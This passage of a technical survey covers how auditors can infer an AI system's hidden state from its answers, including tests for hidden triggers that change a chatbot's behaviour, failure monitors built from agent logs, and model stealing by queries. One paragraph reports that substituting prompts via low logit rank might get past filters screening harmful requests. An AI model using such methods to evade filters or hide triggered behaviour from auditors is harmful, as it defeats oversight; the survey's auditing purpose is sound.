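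An unfinished hypothesis may still predict very well. Suppose the test strings come from a source that opens a bracket with probability 1/4 at each step, and otherwise closes one, or stops if none is open. Only about one string in 89,000 ever has ten brackets open at once. An automaton with 11 states classifies all the others correctly, so it would pass a test on 5,300 strings from this source about 94% of the time.

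### Distinct rows and independent rows

L*'s table is a small part of an infinite matrix, the Hankel matrix, which has a row for every history and a column for every future. Each entry is the system's answer to the history followed by the future. The number of behavioural states is the number of distinct rows. Spectral methods instead use the rank, which is the smallest number of rows whose weighted sums, with negative weights allowed, give all the others. The rank can't exceed the number of distinct rows, but it can be much smaller.

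The Simple Nonunifilar Source, a hidden Markov model with two hidden states, shows how large the difference can be. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and writes symbols, and an observer sees only the symbols. Unlike in a PDFA, the current state and the symbol written don't always determine the next state. The two states are called Idle and Ready here, and the model starts in Idle.

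- In Idle, it always writes a. It then stays in Idle or moves to Ready, each with probability 1/2.
- In Ready, it writes b and returns to Idle with probability 1/2. Otherwise it writes a and stays in Ready.

Suppose the source has written m a's since the last b, or since the start. The probability of writing them all and still being in Idle is 1/2^m. The move to Ready could have happened at any of the m a's, and each of those paths also has probability 1/2^m. Ready is therefore m times as likely as Idle, and the next symbol is b with probability m/(2(m + 1)).

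This gives 0, 1/4, 1/3, 3/8, 2/5 and so on, which approaches 1/2 but never repeats. So the source has infinitely many behavioural states, although its matrix has rank two.

| History | Future begins with b | Future begins with ab | Future begins with aab |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| a | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| aa | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| aaa | 3/8 | 1/4 | 5/32 |

The row for aa is 4/3 times the row for a, minus 1/3 times the row for ε. Every other row is also a linear combination of these two, because after any history the source is in either Idle or Ready, so the probability of any future is a weighted average of its probabilities from those two states.

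A finite automaton can only approximate this source. Five states are enough to keep every next-symbol probability within 0.05 of its true value, since one state can stand for all histories with four or more a's. The same construction needs 50 states for a tolerance of 0.005. *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes* (2013) confirms that any model in which state and symbol determine the next state needs infinitely many states to match the source exactly. It reports fitting machines with one to five states to data from the source, and states that the estimated complexity should grow with the amount of data. According to *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014), recording the source's behavioural state takes about 2.71 bits on average, while recording its hidden state takes one bit.

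But even an auditor with unlimited queries may be unable to identify the hidden states. *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* (2020) gives two versions of this source that generate the same process, although the source stays in Idle with probability 1/2 in one and 1/3 in the other. The processes match because the time between two b's is the sum of a wait in Idle and a wait in Ready, and swapping the two waiting-time distributions doesn't change the distribution of the total. After one a, the first version is in Idle with probability 1/2 and the second with probability 1/3, and no query can show which is right.

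### Predictive states and beliefs

Several fields define state by what it predicts. In computational mechanics, which studies the structure of random processes, two histories belong to the same predictive state, or causal state, if every future has the same probability after either one. This is Myhill–Nerode equivalence with exact probabilities in place of accept-or-reject answers. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) notes that researchers in reinforcement learning arrived at the same idea independently.

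If the process comes from a known hidden Markov model, an observer can predict it by tracking a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the history. Let η be the row vector of these probabilities. For each symbol x, let T(x) be the matrix of probabilities of writing x while moving from one hidden state to another. After x, the new belief is

η′ = η T(x) / (sum of the entries of η T(x)).

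For the source above, the belief after m a's is 1/(m + 1) for Idle and m/(m + 1) for Ready. Beliefs can form much more complicated patterns. Mess3, a source with three hidden states, has uncountably many predictive states, which form a fractal, so no useful list of them exists. *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) nevertheless recovered them from data, using only two coordinates to describe each state.

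There is evidence that transformers represent such beliefs. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a small transformer on strings from Mess3, then fitted a linear map from its 64 final-layer activations to the correct belief for each string. The map reproduced the fractal, including on strings they had left out of the fitting. The pattern emerged gradually during training and disappeared when they shuffled the beliefs among the strings.

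Their second experiment, which bears more directly on hidden state, used a source that writes two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. This source has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol and differ only in their predictions for later ones. Distances between the transformer's representations closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95), but not distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). The transformer had therefore kept information that did not show in its next-symbol prediction. Shai and colleagues had to combine activations from several layers to recover all of this information, because the final layer had lost some of the distinctions between belief states.

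Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, extended this to six open language models with up to 9 billion parameters, none trained on such sources. They prompted each language model with 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden Markov models, and it had to work out the pattern from the prompt. Linear maps recovered the beliefs from the activations with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the part of the activations that encoded the belief, the language model's predictions shifted towards those implied by the new belief.

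The activations often contained more information about the source than the models used in their predictions. On four representative sources, Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as accurately as a predictor that sees only the last 4 to 11 symbols. For most combinations of model and source, a simple trained readout from the activations predicted the source better than the model's own output did. An audit based on answers alone would miss that extra information. But Balcells and colleagues chose sources that the models could predict well, and they warn that a linear map can find apparent structure that the model doesn't represent.

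### Learning hidden Markov models by queries

To use rank in an outside audit, the learner has to find the right rows by queries. *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* (Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2023) generalises L* to do this. Its algorithm works on strings of a fixed length T and builds a separate basis for each length of history. The paper first assumes that a query returns the exact probability of a chosen future after a chosen history.

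L* stores one prefix for each state, but this learner stores a basis, a set of histories whose rows generate the others. For each symbol, it solves a system of linear equations to find how reading that symbol changes the weights. It then samples strings from the source and compares its predictions with the true probabilities. It uses any wrong prediction as a counterexample to enlarge the basis. If all the predictions on a large enough sample are right, then with high probability its model is close to the source.

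The number of queries is polynomial in the rank and the length of the strings. A hidden Markov model with S states has rank at most S, however many predictive states it has. For the source above, a basis of at most two histories is enough, whereas L* would never finish.

Learning is harder when each query returns only one random continuation of the chosen history, as with a chatbot. The learner multiplies one estimated matrix per symbol, so small errors can grow exponentially with the length of the string. Kakade and colleagues control these errors only for sources with high "fidelity", a condition that keeps sampling noise from hiding the differences between rows. They left open whether every low-rank source can be learned efficiently from such samples.

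*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) proved that any low-rank language model can be learned with a number of queries polynomial in the rank, the alphabet size, the string length and the inverse of the permitted error. The learner corrects its estimate after each symbol by projecting it onto a suitable set of distributions, which stops the errors from compounding. These corrections take extra computation whenever the learned model generates text, but no further queries.

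Choosing the histories can make learning much easier. Suppose a source writes random bits and then a final bit that says, with some noise, whether the number of 1s in certain secret positions is odd. Researchers widely believe that finding the positions from random samples is computationally hard. With conditional queries, the learner can easily test each position by setting it to 1 and all the others to 0, then sampling the final bit repeatedly to see whether it is usually 1.

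### Do real language models have low rank?

In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) tested a version of this idea on real models, using logits instead of probabilities. A token's logit here is its log probability minus the average log probability over the whole vocabulary. Each row of their matrix is a history, and each column pairs a future with a possible next token. The entry is that token's logit after the history followed by the future.

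The experiments covered OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and versions of Llama, Gemma and Mamba with 1 to 1.4 billion. Mamba is not a transformer. The largest matrices had about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, mostly fragments of Wikipedia articles. With 50 likely tokens for each future, a matrix of that size has about 5 billion entries.

None of these matrices has exactly low rank. How well a low-rank matrix can approximate them depends on their singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes. Golowich and colleagues found that the i-th singular value is roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α = 0.536 for the larger OLMo model. When α is above 1/2, for any given relative error, some fixed rank is enough however large the matrix becomes, but when α is below 1/2, the rank needed for a small error grows in proportion to the matrix's size. Before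 training, the smaller OLMo model had an exponent of 0.374.

The design of the models doesn't guarantee this structure. The last layer of a language model computes all the next-token logits from one vector, which limits the rank of a matrix with only the empty future. Nothing comparable limits the rank for longer futures, so it could grow exponentially with their length.

The low rank let Golowich and colleagues express the effect of a target prompt as a weighted sum of the effects of other prompts. To compute the weights, they first had to query the smaller OLMo model on the target prompt followed by various futures. They then generated text by querying the model on the other prompts alone. This worked to some extent even when the other prompts were random sequences of tokens. When the target prompt was the opening of an article about a radio station, one continuation described the station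 as "locally owned by Quad Cities Radio". The researchers suggest that such a method might get around filters that screen prompts for harmful requests.

They also prove that, for strings of a fixed length, a model has logit rank at most d exactly when an input-switched affine network with d hidden numbers can reproduce it. This is a simple recurrent network in which each token has its own matrix. If x is the current hidden vector, the next-token logits are Bx, and token z changes the vector to A(z)x. In the theorem, the matrices may also depend on the position in the string. A PDFA that gives every symbol a positive probability is a special case in which the vector has a single 1 that marks the current state, and each symbol's matrix moves the 1 to the next state.

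These matrices are "low-rank" only in a weak sense, though. If the singular values followed the power law forever with an exponent of 0.536, the relative error of the best approximation would fall only as the rank to the power −0.036, so halving the error would take over 200 million times the rank. The error in predicted probabilities may fall faster. Golowich and colleagues found the exponent nearly unchanged across matrix sizes, but also noted that it tends to fall slightly as the matrix grows, which matters because it is only just above the threshold.

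The rank also depends on whether the answers are recorded as probabilities or logits. In the two-state source, the log-odds of b after m a's are log(m/(m + 2)). This sequence satisfies no finite linear recurrence, so the rank of the logit matrix grows without limit as the strings get longer, even though the probability matrix has rank two. An auditor would therefore have to report which matrix they measured, just as one who sorts probabilities into bins has to report the bins.

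### A learning guarantee for approximately low rank

*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, December 2025) gives an algorithm for learning models whose logits are only approximately low-rank. The learner can query the next-token logits after any history. If a matrix of rank d is close to the true logits on average, the learner finds a model whose distribution over whole strings is close to the original. Its running time and number of queries are polynomial in d, the vocabulary size and the string length.

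The theorem guarantees a small error only if the approximation improves quickly as the rank grows. In the smaller OLMo model, the average error falls roughly as the rank to the power −0.1. Raising the rank from 5 to 500 therefore reduces the error by only about 37%, and halving the error takes about a thousand times the rank. Low logit rank is a more realistic assumption for a language model than a small DFA, but the measured models don't yet satisfy the theorem's condition, which requires the error to fall much faster.

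Golowich and colleagues applied a simplified version of the algorithm to a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories. They learned a model of rank 4,000, which wrote recognisable but clumsy stories. Even for an original model this small, the auditor would have thousands of coordinates to interpret.

### Restricting the tests

Limiting the length of the suffixes also keeps the number of states finite. For balanced brackets with suffixes of at most h symbols, there are only h + 2 classes. Histories with up to h open brackets are grouped by the number open, which gives h + 1 classes. All deeper histories share the remaining class with the strings that no suffix of any length can balance, because no suffix of at most h symbols can complete any of them.

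However, these classes don't form an ordinary automaton. After one closing bracket, a history with h + 1 open brackets has only h left, and a suffix of length h can now separate it from a string that no suffix can make valid. The limit on suffix length has to shrink by one with each symbol read. The states in Nixon's theorem for bounded testers, which compares only histories of the same length, therefore depend on the time step.

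Nixon's experiments show how the number of classes grows. In Tiger, a standard planning problem, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and an agent can listen for noisy clues before choosing which door to open. The table compares testers that follow any fixed schedule of actions with testers that only repeat one action.

| Horizon (steps) | Possible histories | Classes for scheduled actions | Classes for one repeated action |
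|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 31 | 16 | 11 |
| 6 | 127 | 64 | 22 |
| 8 | 511 | 256 | 37 |
| 10 | 2,047 | 1,024 | 56 |

The number of classes is always finite, but for the stronger testers it doubles with every step. The computation required by Nixon's exact method also grows exponentially with the horizon. With a horizon of ten steps, finding the best plan took about one second on the original problem and 20 minutes with the classes.

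The weaker testers give a manageable number of classes because they merge histories that a better-planned test would separate. Randomness can also help a tester. Nixon constructs a case in which a tester separates two histories if it chooses between two actions by a coin flip, but not if it always takes the same one.

For an auditor, the horizon can be the maximum length of a conversation. If a service ends every conversation after ten messages, differences that would appear only later don't matter to its users.

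### What a vector leaves out

With a DFA, an auditor can state that a history leads to Open and list the moves from there. A low-rank model instead represents the history as a point in a vector space. This suits behaviour that changes gradually, such as a chatbot that becomes slightly more willing to grant a request with each friendly message. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains that histories with nearby predictive vectors must lead to similar predictions, whereas the names of two automaton states don't show how similar the states are.

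The coordinates have no fixed meaning, because two low-rank models of the same system can use different basis histories and have different matrices, yet make identical predictions. Two auditors can therefore compare minimal DFAs state by state, but they can't compare low-rank models coordinate by coordinate. The weights may also be negative, as in the row for aa, so one can't always read them as the probabilities of being in certain states. The auditors can agree on the rank and the predictions, but neither directly shows whether the model retains the key.

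A PDFA with N states has a probability matrix of rank at most N, so finding five independent rows proves that the system has at least five behavioural states. But a low rank doesn't limit the number of states, as the two-state source shows. With sampled answers, the auditor also has to decide whether a small singular value is real or noise.

Low-rank approximation is also bad at finding rare triggers. If only one of 10,000 histories in a matrix contains the trigger, its row contributes only a ten-thousandth of the average error, so the best approximation may ignore it. L* would keep a separate state for that history even if only one answer differed.

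An auditor can still use these vectors, like a network's hidden vectors, to choose which histories to compare. The auditor can also use the learned model to find the future for which its predictions differ most between two histories, then query the real system on each history followed by that future.

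## Can the equivalence test be used without extracting an automaton?

The Myhill–Nerode definition compares two prefixes at a time, so an auditor who already knows the correct automaton doesn't have to learn one from the model. If a chatbot is supposed to behave like the latch, the auditor can check that it gives the same answers after kn and nkrn, which should both lead to Open. The auditor can also check that a request gets different answers after n and after k. Such tests are possible even when a system has too many states to list.

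*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a set of scores and applies them to models of taxi routes, board games and logic puzzles, where the rules can be written as a DFA.

### Why next-token accuracy can mislead

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model generates exactly the right language if and only if, after every legal prefix, the next symbols it can produce are exactly the legal ones. But getting the next symbol right almost all the time guarantees very little, as they show with the game of cumulative Connect-4.

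Two players take turns dropping disks into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, ignoring lines of four, until the grid is full. A move is legal if its column has room, so the state is the number of disks in each column, which gives about 10²¹ states. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 keeps track of nothing and has a single behavioural state. Yet no column is full in about 99.3% of the game's states, and in those states every move is legal.

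### The Myhill–Nerode boundary

Suppose column 1 has room for five more disks on one board and three on another, while the other columns are nearly empty and the same on both boards. The move sequences 1, 11 and 111 are legal on both boards, but 1111 is legal only on the first. The Myhill–Nerode boundary between two states is the set of suffixes that are legal from the first state and become illegal from the second only at their last symbol. Here it includes 1111 and 12111.

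Random suffixes can easily miss the boundary. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, a suffix of four moves can separate two boards, but about 8.8 × 10²⁷ suffixes of 29 moves do not.

A suffix counts as accepted if the model gives each of its tokens a probability above a threshold ε, normally 0.01. The test uses this rule to find the model's boundary and compares it with the true one.

| Score | Where the two prefixes lead | What it measures |
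|---|---|---|
| Compression precision | Same state | How often the model accepts the same suffixes after both |
| Distinction recall | Different states | Share of the true boundary that the model accepts after the first prefix and rejects after the second |
| Distinction precision | Different states | Share of the model's boundary that is legal after the first prefix and illegal after the second |

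The Connect-4 model that tracks nothing accepts every suffix after every prefix, so its compression is a perfect 1 but its distinction recall is 0. The two scores have to be read together. Recall is low when the model misses distinctions in the rules, and compression is low when it makes distinctions the rules don't require. An auditor looking for hidden state would care most about low compression, because the model's answers then depend on something in the history that should no longer matter.

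Both boundaries are usually too large to list. To estimate compression, the researchers sample 30 continuations after one prefix and check whether the model also accepts them after the other. The pair fails if the model rejects any of them, so more samples can only lower the score. For distinction recall, they use only the suffixes in the true boundary that have at most five symbols.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

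The main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training string gave a start, a destination, a list of turns such as north or southwest, and an end marker. Each state combines the current intersection with the destination, so the correct automaton has about 21 million states.

Vafa and colleagues trained three transformers from scratch, each on a different kind of route. A model with 89 million parameters learned from 2.9 million shortest paths between real taxi pickup and drop-off points. The other two models had 1.5 billion parameters each. One learned from 31 million shortest paths with simulated traffic, and the other from 91 million random walks. The last two columns of the table show how many routes remained valid when each turn the model chose had the given probability of being replaced by the legal turn it ranked lowest.

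| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid with 10% detours | Valid with 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |

The random-walk model separated different states almost perfectly. But for half of the states tested, it accepted a continuation after one route and rejected it after another route to the same place. Testing only single-symbol suffixes would have missed this, because the model's compression on those was 100%. A map drawn from routes the model generated included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets.

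The random-walk model had the best scores and also performed best under detours. With only three models, though, this is weak evidence that the scores predict robustness. The other two models had learned only from efficient routes, so detours took them into unfamiliar situations. Their training could also lower distinction recall directly, because they may give a very low probability to a legal turn in the wrong direction. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) similarly argue in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* that training on strong chess games doesn't teach a model to tell illegal moves from bad ones.

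### Othello and seating puzzles

The Othello results show the same pattern. A model trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on distinction recall, while one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 and 1.00. With random detours on 10% of moves, the championship model completed 5% of its games legally and the synthetic model completed 97%. Earlier tests of next-move accuracy and of the board position encoded in the activations had shown little difference between the two models.

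Vafa and colleagues tested large language models on puzzles in which three people sit in three seats. A prefix is a list of clues, such as who sits in seat 1, and the state is the set of seating arrangements that are still possible. The model has to judge whether a further statement is consistent with the clues. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the full arrangement, but scored only 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. Of the eight models tested, all now long out of date, Qwen 1.5 110B had the highest compression score, 0.53.

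GPT-4's low compression score is also hard to interpret. A pair of clue lists failed if GPT-4 gave different verdicts on any of five further statements. If it had judged 16% of statements wrongly at random, all five pairs of verdicts would have agreed only 21% of the time, which is the score it got. So we can't tell from the score whether GPT-4 lost track of the clues or understood them and then misjudged the new statements.

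### Does the threshold decide the result?

Balogh and Jelasity object that the taxi scores require an "ad hoc probability threshold parameter". The original paper tests other thresholds on smaller samples than in the main experiment, and the results partly support the objection.

| Threshold | Compression, random walks | Recall, random walks | Compression, shortest paths | Recall, shortest paths |
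|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.29 |

Lowering the threshold makes the model accept more suffixes, both legal and illegal. At a threshold of 0.000001, the random-walk model accepts so many that its compression is nearly perfect, but its recall falls below that of the shortest-paths model. At 0.0001, it does well on both scores, and its distinction precision is 1.00. Top-p acceptance with p = 0.999 gives a similar result, with compression of 0.73 and recall of 1.00.

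Vafa and colleagues conclude that every model is incoherent at any threshold, and indeed no threshold gives a perfect result on all three scores. But how badly the random-walk model does depends heavily on the threshold, and the finding that it fails for half of the states holds only near 0.01. Instead of a single compression score, an auditor should report the score across the full range of thresholds, along with recall.

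Balogh and Jelasity avoid the threshold by looking only at the model's chosen move. In their chess test, an opponent plays legal moves selected to provoke an illegal reply. They trained 24 models and got illegal replies from all of them. One such game proves that a model doesn't always follow the rules, and the method also works for rules that no DFA can express. However, it doesn't compare histories, so a model that plays a different legal move depending on how the same position arose would pass, even though its answers reveal extra state.

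### Repetitions of the taxi experiment

Later work also found low scores for shortest paths. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a similar model and found a compression of 0.108, a distinction precision of 0.357 and a recall of 0.210. They then trained models to predict several tokens ahead while keeping the models' internal representations consistent with the actual route. The best version raised compression only to 0.143, and its distinction precision fell to 0.285.

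The random-walk result improved with more training. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, made six passes over the training data instead of one because performance was still improving after the first. Ordinary training then gave a compression of 0.65, and their method, which also trains the model to predict its next internal state, gave 0.71. With random detours at 75% of steps, 85% of routes were valid with ordinary training and 95% with their method.

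But compression did not predict robustness to detours across all their models. One model, trained to predict several future tokens jointly, had a compression of 0.32, half the value from ordinary training, yet 87% of its routes remained valid after detours.

### A faithful map with inconsistent answers

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) retested the original random-walk model and got a compression of 0.524. They also found that its activations encode the taxi's current intersection. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the activations correctly at least 90% of the time. The model also uses this information. When they edited the activations to indicate a different intersection, the model usually chose the turn that was correct for the new position.

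Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. In every pair, including the 94 that failed, the activations at the end of both routes indicated the correct shared intersection. So the model had the correct position when the test began. They argue that it loses track of the position later, during a long continuation.

The way the test works makes this plausible. Thirty continuations of 80 turns contain 2,400 tokens, and a single rejected token fails the pair. If rejections were independent, a rejection rate of one in about 3,500 tokens would fail half of all pairs. To test their explanation, Beckmann and colleagues kept 60 pairs of routes fixed and changed only the destination.

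| Moves to the destination | Compression | Illegal moves per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.983 | 0.06 |
| 12–20 | 0.933 | 0.11 |
| 31–45 | 0.700 | 1.18 |
| 61–99 | 0.167 | 9.18 |

Strengthening the signal for the correct intersection after every move raised the model's overall compression from 0.524 to 0.691. This is good evidence that many failures occur because the model loses track of its position on a largely correct map, and it undermines the 2024 conclusion that this model was "very far from recovering" the street map. This conclusion does not extend to the two models trained on shortest paths, for which the same method reliably identified only 13% and 17% of intersections.

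The compression failures are still real differences in behaviour, because a continuation that the model accepts after one route but not the other is a distinguishing suffix. The two routes therefore lead to different behavioural states and different internal states. Both internal states can indicate the same intersection but differ in the strength of that signal or the noise around it. An auditor can report that the model's answers depend on more of the route than they should, but can't infer that its map is wrong.

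### Other ways to compare histories

Three of the original researchers have since developed a different test, described in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They repeatedly train a model on small artificial datasets that fit a proposed set of states, then examine how it generalises. A model that has learned those states should tend to generalise in ways consistent with them. According to Beckmann and colleagues, this work found that models tend to group states with the same legal next moves, as a test using only one-symbol suffixes would. An outside auditor usually can't run this test, because it requires training the model further.

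Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, apply a similar comparison to ordinary text. By their criterion, a model should give the same distribution of replies to prompts with the same purpose, and different distributions to prompts with different purposes. They create paraphrases by translating a prompt through several languages and back into English, then measure how much of the variation in replies comes from purpose and how much from wording. Among five Llama and Gemma models, the larger ones generally responded more to purpose, though the gains were uneven and often modest.

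This requires judging which prompts are equivalent, but it doesn't require an automaton. However, it compares only the immediate replies, so it would miss a difference that appears only after a later request, like the one between n and k on the latch.

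## Can an agent's behaviour be summarised as a state machine?

An agent is a program that lets a language model call tools, such as a browser or a command line, and use the results to choose its next step. Its log can run to thousands of words, but most steps belong to a few types, such as searching, editing a file or asking the user a question. If a program replaces each step with a symbol for its type, the log becomes a short string, and a learning algorithm can look for one automaton that fits many logs. The result depends heavily on which steps get the same symbol and which sequences of steps are treated as leading to the same state.

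### When is an agent a finite-state machine?

*Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) answers this question for the controller, the software that runs the model in a loop and manages its memory. The paper assumes finitely many possible inputs and actions at each step. Under that assumption, the sequences of inputs and actions that can occur are limited by what the controller can store between steps.

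| What the controller can store | Possible sequences |
|---|---|
| A fixed amount of information | A regular language |
| A stack of unfinished subtasks, with access only to the top one | A context-free language, like balanced brackets |
| Notes or files that it can extend and reread without limit | Any language that a computer program can list |

With bounded memory, the agent and its environment together form a finite Markov chain, which moves between states with fixed probabilities. If the tools' behaviour is partly unknown, the agent and environment form a Markov decision process instead. The proofs require an abstraction that is "exact for control", meaning that if it puts two situations in the same state, every input must allow the same actions and next states in both.

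This condition covers which moves are possible but not how likely they are. In the probabilistic latch, every symbol is possible both before and after a key, so a single-state abstraction satisfies the condition, even though the key raises the probability of r from 0.1 to 0.5. The Markov chain gets the probabilities right only if its states include everything that influences the model's choices. Koohestani and colleagues acknowledge that text in the model's context window can carry information that the controller's states leave out. This gap is serious for an auditor because an agent keeps much of what it has read in its context.

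### The strategies of a penetration-testing agent

In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) learned Markov chains from the logs of a security-testing agent that tried to gain administrator rights on 12 deliberately vulnerable virtual machines. The agent used DeepSeek V4 Flash and made 20 attempts on each machine, with at most 20 steps per attempt.

A language model did the abstraction. It proposed categories for the agent's actions and their outputs, merged categories that meant the same thing, and then gave each step one action category and one output category. A step might become "checked permissions, found a weakness".

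The researchers then used Alergia, a state-merging algorithm from 1994. It starts from a tree of all the strings and merges two nodes if similar events follow them with similar frequencies, both immediately and further down the tree. Unlike L*, it sends no queries.

The chains showed habits that are hard to see in any single log. The agent usually began by gathering information, and on one machine it often followed this with a malformed command. After finding that machine's weakness, the agent exploited it immediately in only 30% of cases and otherwise explored further first. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues point out that the chain doesn't show why.

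Two of the chains had 57 and 41 states, and the researchers simplified each to seven states to make them readable. One simplification grouped a step that was important for success with mostly exploratory steps. The probabilities are also rough, because each chain is based on 20 attempts of at most 20 steps. That gives at most 400 steps per chain, or an average of about seven per state in the 57-state chain.

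The chains still contained useful information about the task. A 14-billion-parameter model succeeded in 1 of 60 attempts alone, and in 23 of 60 when a program tracked its position in the chain and suggested each next step. For an 8-billion-parameter model, successes rose from 3 to 17. The program could also use commands recorded from the stronger model, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the states.

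### Small machines from twelve datasets

In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler method on twelve public datasets of logs from coding, web browsing, customer service and other tasks. They merged all histories that ended in the same event, then dropped any move that occurred only once, unless it was the only way out of its state. Their alphabets had 6 to 42 symbols, mostly based on the tool called or the type of message.

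The machines had 7 to 43 states and a replay fitness of at least 0.997 on logs not used to build them. Replay fitness is the average share of a log's events that the machine can follow. The results for SWE-agent, a dataset of 2,000 coding logs, show that it has to be considered together with the number of states.

| Method | States | Replay fitness |
|---|---|---|
| EDSM | 1 | 1.000 |
| Merging by last event | 25 | 0.999 |
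| Alergia | 35 | 0.999 |
| RPNI (stopped after two minutes) | 59,510 | 0.646 |

EDSM and RPNI are older algorithms that need examples of strings the target rejects. Without such examples, EDSM merged everything into one state that accepts any string, so its perfect fitness was uninformative. RPNI merged almost nothing, so it fitted new logs badly. By contrast, Cho and colleagues' machines rejected all random strings and at least 99.9% of logs with their events shuffled, on eight datasets of real logs with known outcomes.

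The machines in *Automata from Agent Traces* are not minimal in the Myhill–Nerode sense, although the abstract on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference, calls them "provably minimal". The full paper states that the construction does not give the minimal DFA of the observed strings. Each machine has one state per symbol plus a start state, so two interchangeable search tools would get separate states even if the same events could follow both. Histories with different futures share a state if their last events match. The number of states is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on the number of behavioural states.

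The same abstract claims "zero structural variance", which in the full paper means that five random splits of the data gave the same number of states. This is bound to happen whenever all the splits contain the same symbols, so it is weak evidence about the agents. The full paper's abstract now claims only "near-identical topology".

### Predicting the next step and failure

The machine's current state is just the last event, and a table of which event follows which predicted equally well on all twelve datasets. Knowing the state reduced the average uncertainty about the next event from 2.44 bits to 0.93 across five datasets. A predictor that used the last seven events left 0.748 bits of uncertainty, and adding the machine's state reduced this only to 0.729.

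Events before the last one can matter too. On SWE-agent, the remaining uncertainty was 1.06 bits given the last event and 0.80 bits given the last two, so the machine merges histories after which the agent behaves differently.

The machines were more useful for organising information. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini the probabilities of the next events and some likely continuations, and asked it to predict an agent's next step. On all eight datasets tested, its accuracy was higher than when it was given a rival method's summaries of successful runs, by 0.8 to 25.3 percentage points.

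To predict failures, the researchers recorded how often each run visited each state, how long its messages there were, and how often errors occurred. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a failing run gets a higher risk score than a successful one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.94 across nine datasets. On SWE-agent the score was 0.80, compared with 0.72 for simpler statistics such as run length and the mix of events. Replay fitness alone scored about 0.5, because failing runs follow the machine as well as successful ones do.

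They also built a monitor that stops SWE-agent runs early, on average after 32% of the steps. Its F1 score, which penalises missed failures and false alarms, was 0.904. Stopping every run would have scored 0.914, since 84% of them failed.

Cho and colleagues suggest that these state machines depend more on the tools and software around a model than on the model itself. In three customer service datasets with logs from four models, a machine built from one model's logs could follow 96% to 99% of the events in another's. That is convenient for monitoring, but it means we can't learn much from such a machine about what is peculiar to one model.

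### How an abstraction can hide a state

Suppose an agent reads messages and answers requests by the latch's rule, so it refuses every request before it reads a key and grants every request after. In 90 of our 100 logs, the agent reads two ordinary messages, refuses a request, reads another message and refuses again. In the other ten, the second message contains a key, so the agent grants both requests.

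If the abstraction has only the symbols "read", "refused" and "granted", it doesn't distinguish the key from any other message. Merging by last event then gives a "read" state in which the agent refused 180 requests and granted 20. The resulting machine has a perfect replay fitness of 1, but it grants one request in ten at random, whereas the real agent never acts at random. It also allows a refusal after an earlier grant, which never happens.

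Giving the key its own symbol doesn't solve the problem. An ordinary message comes between the key and the second request, so merging histories by their last event still combines those with the key and those without it. If only one log in 1,000 contained the key, the rule about rare moves would also delete the move that leads to it, and replay fitness would stay above 0.999.

Alergia does better here. Even with the coarse symbols, it can separate histories with a grant from those without one, because different answers follow them. But the coarse log contains no trace of the key until the agent answers its first request.

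In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a real case of this kind. They trained a small recurrent network to predict when agents will fail, then merged histories with similar failure rates into DFAs. These averaged between 5 and 32 states, depending on the task and how far ahead they predicted, and kept about 91% of the network's score at ranking risky histories. In one DFA for customer service agents, one state had a 13.8% risk of failure within three steps. The researchers then also tracked whether the agent had read any data between changes.

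| History of visits to the state | Visits | Risk of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Read data after its last change | 283 | 9.8% |
| Had not yet read any | 53 | 15.8% |
| Had made two changes without reading in between | 69 | 30.8% |

The DFA merged histories whose risks differed by a factor of three. The researchers found the difference because they already suspected which fact might matter.

### Differences in the logs and differences found by testing

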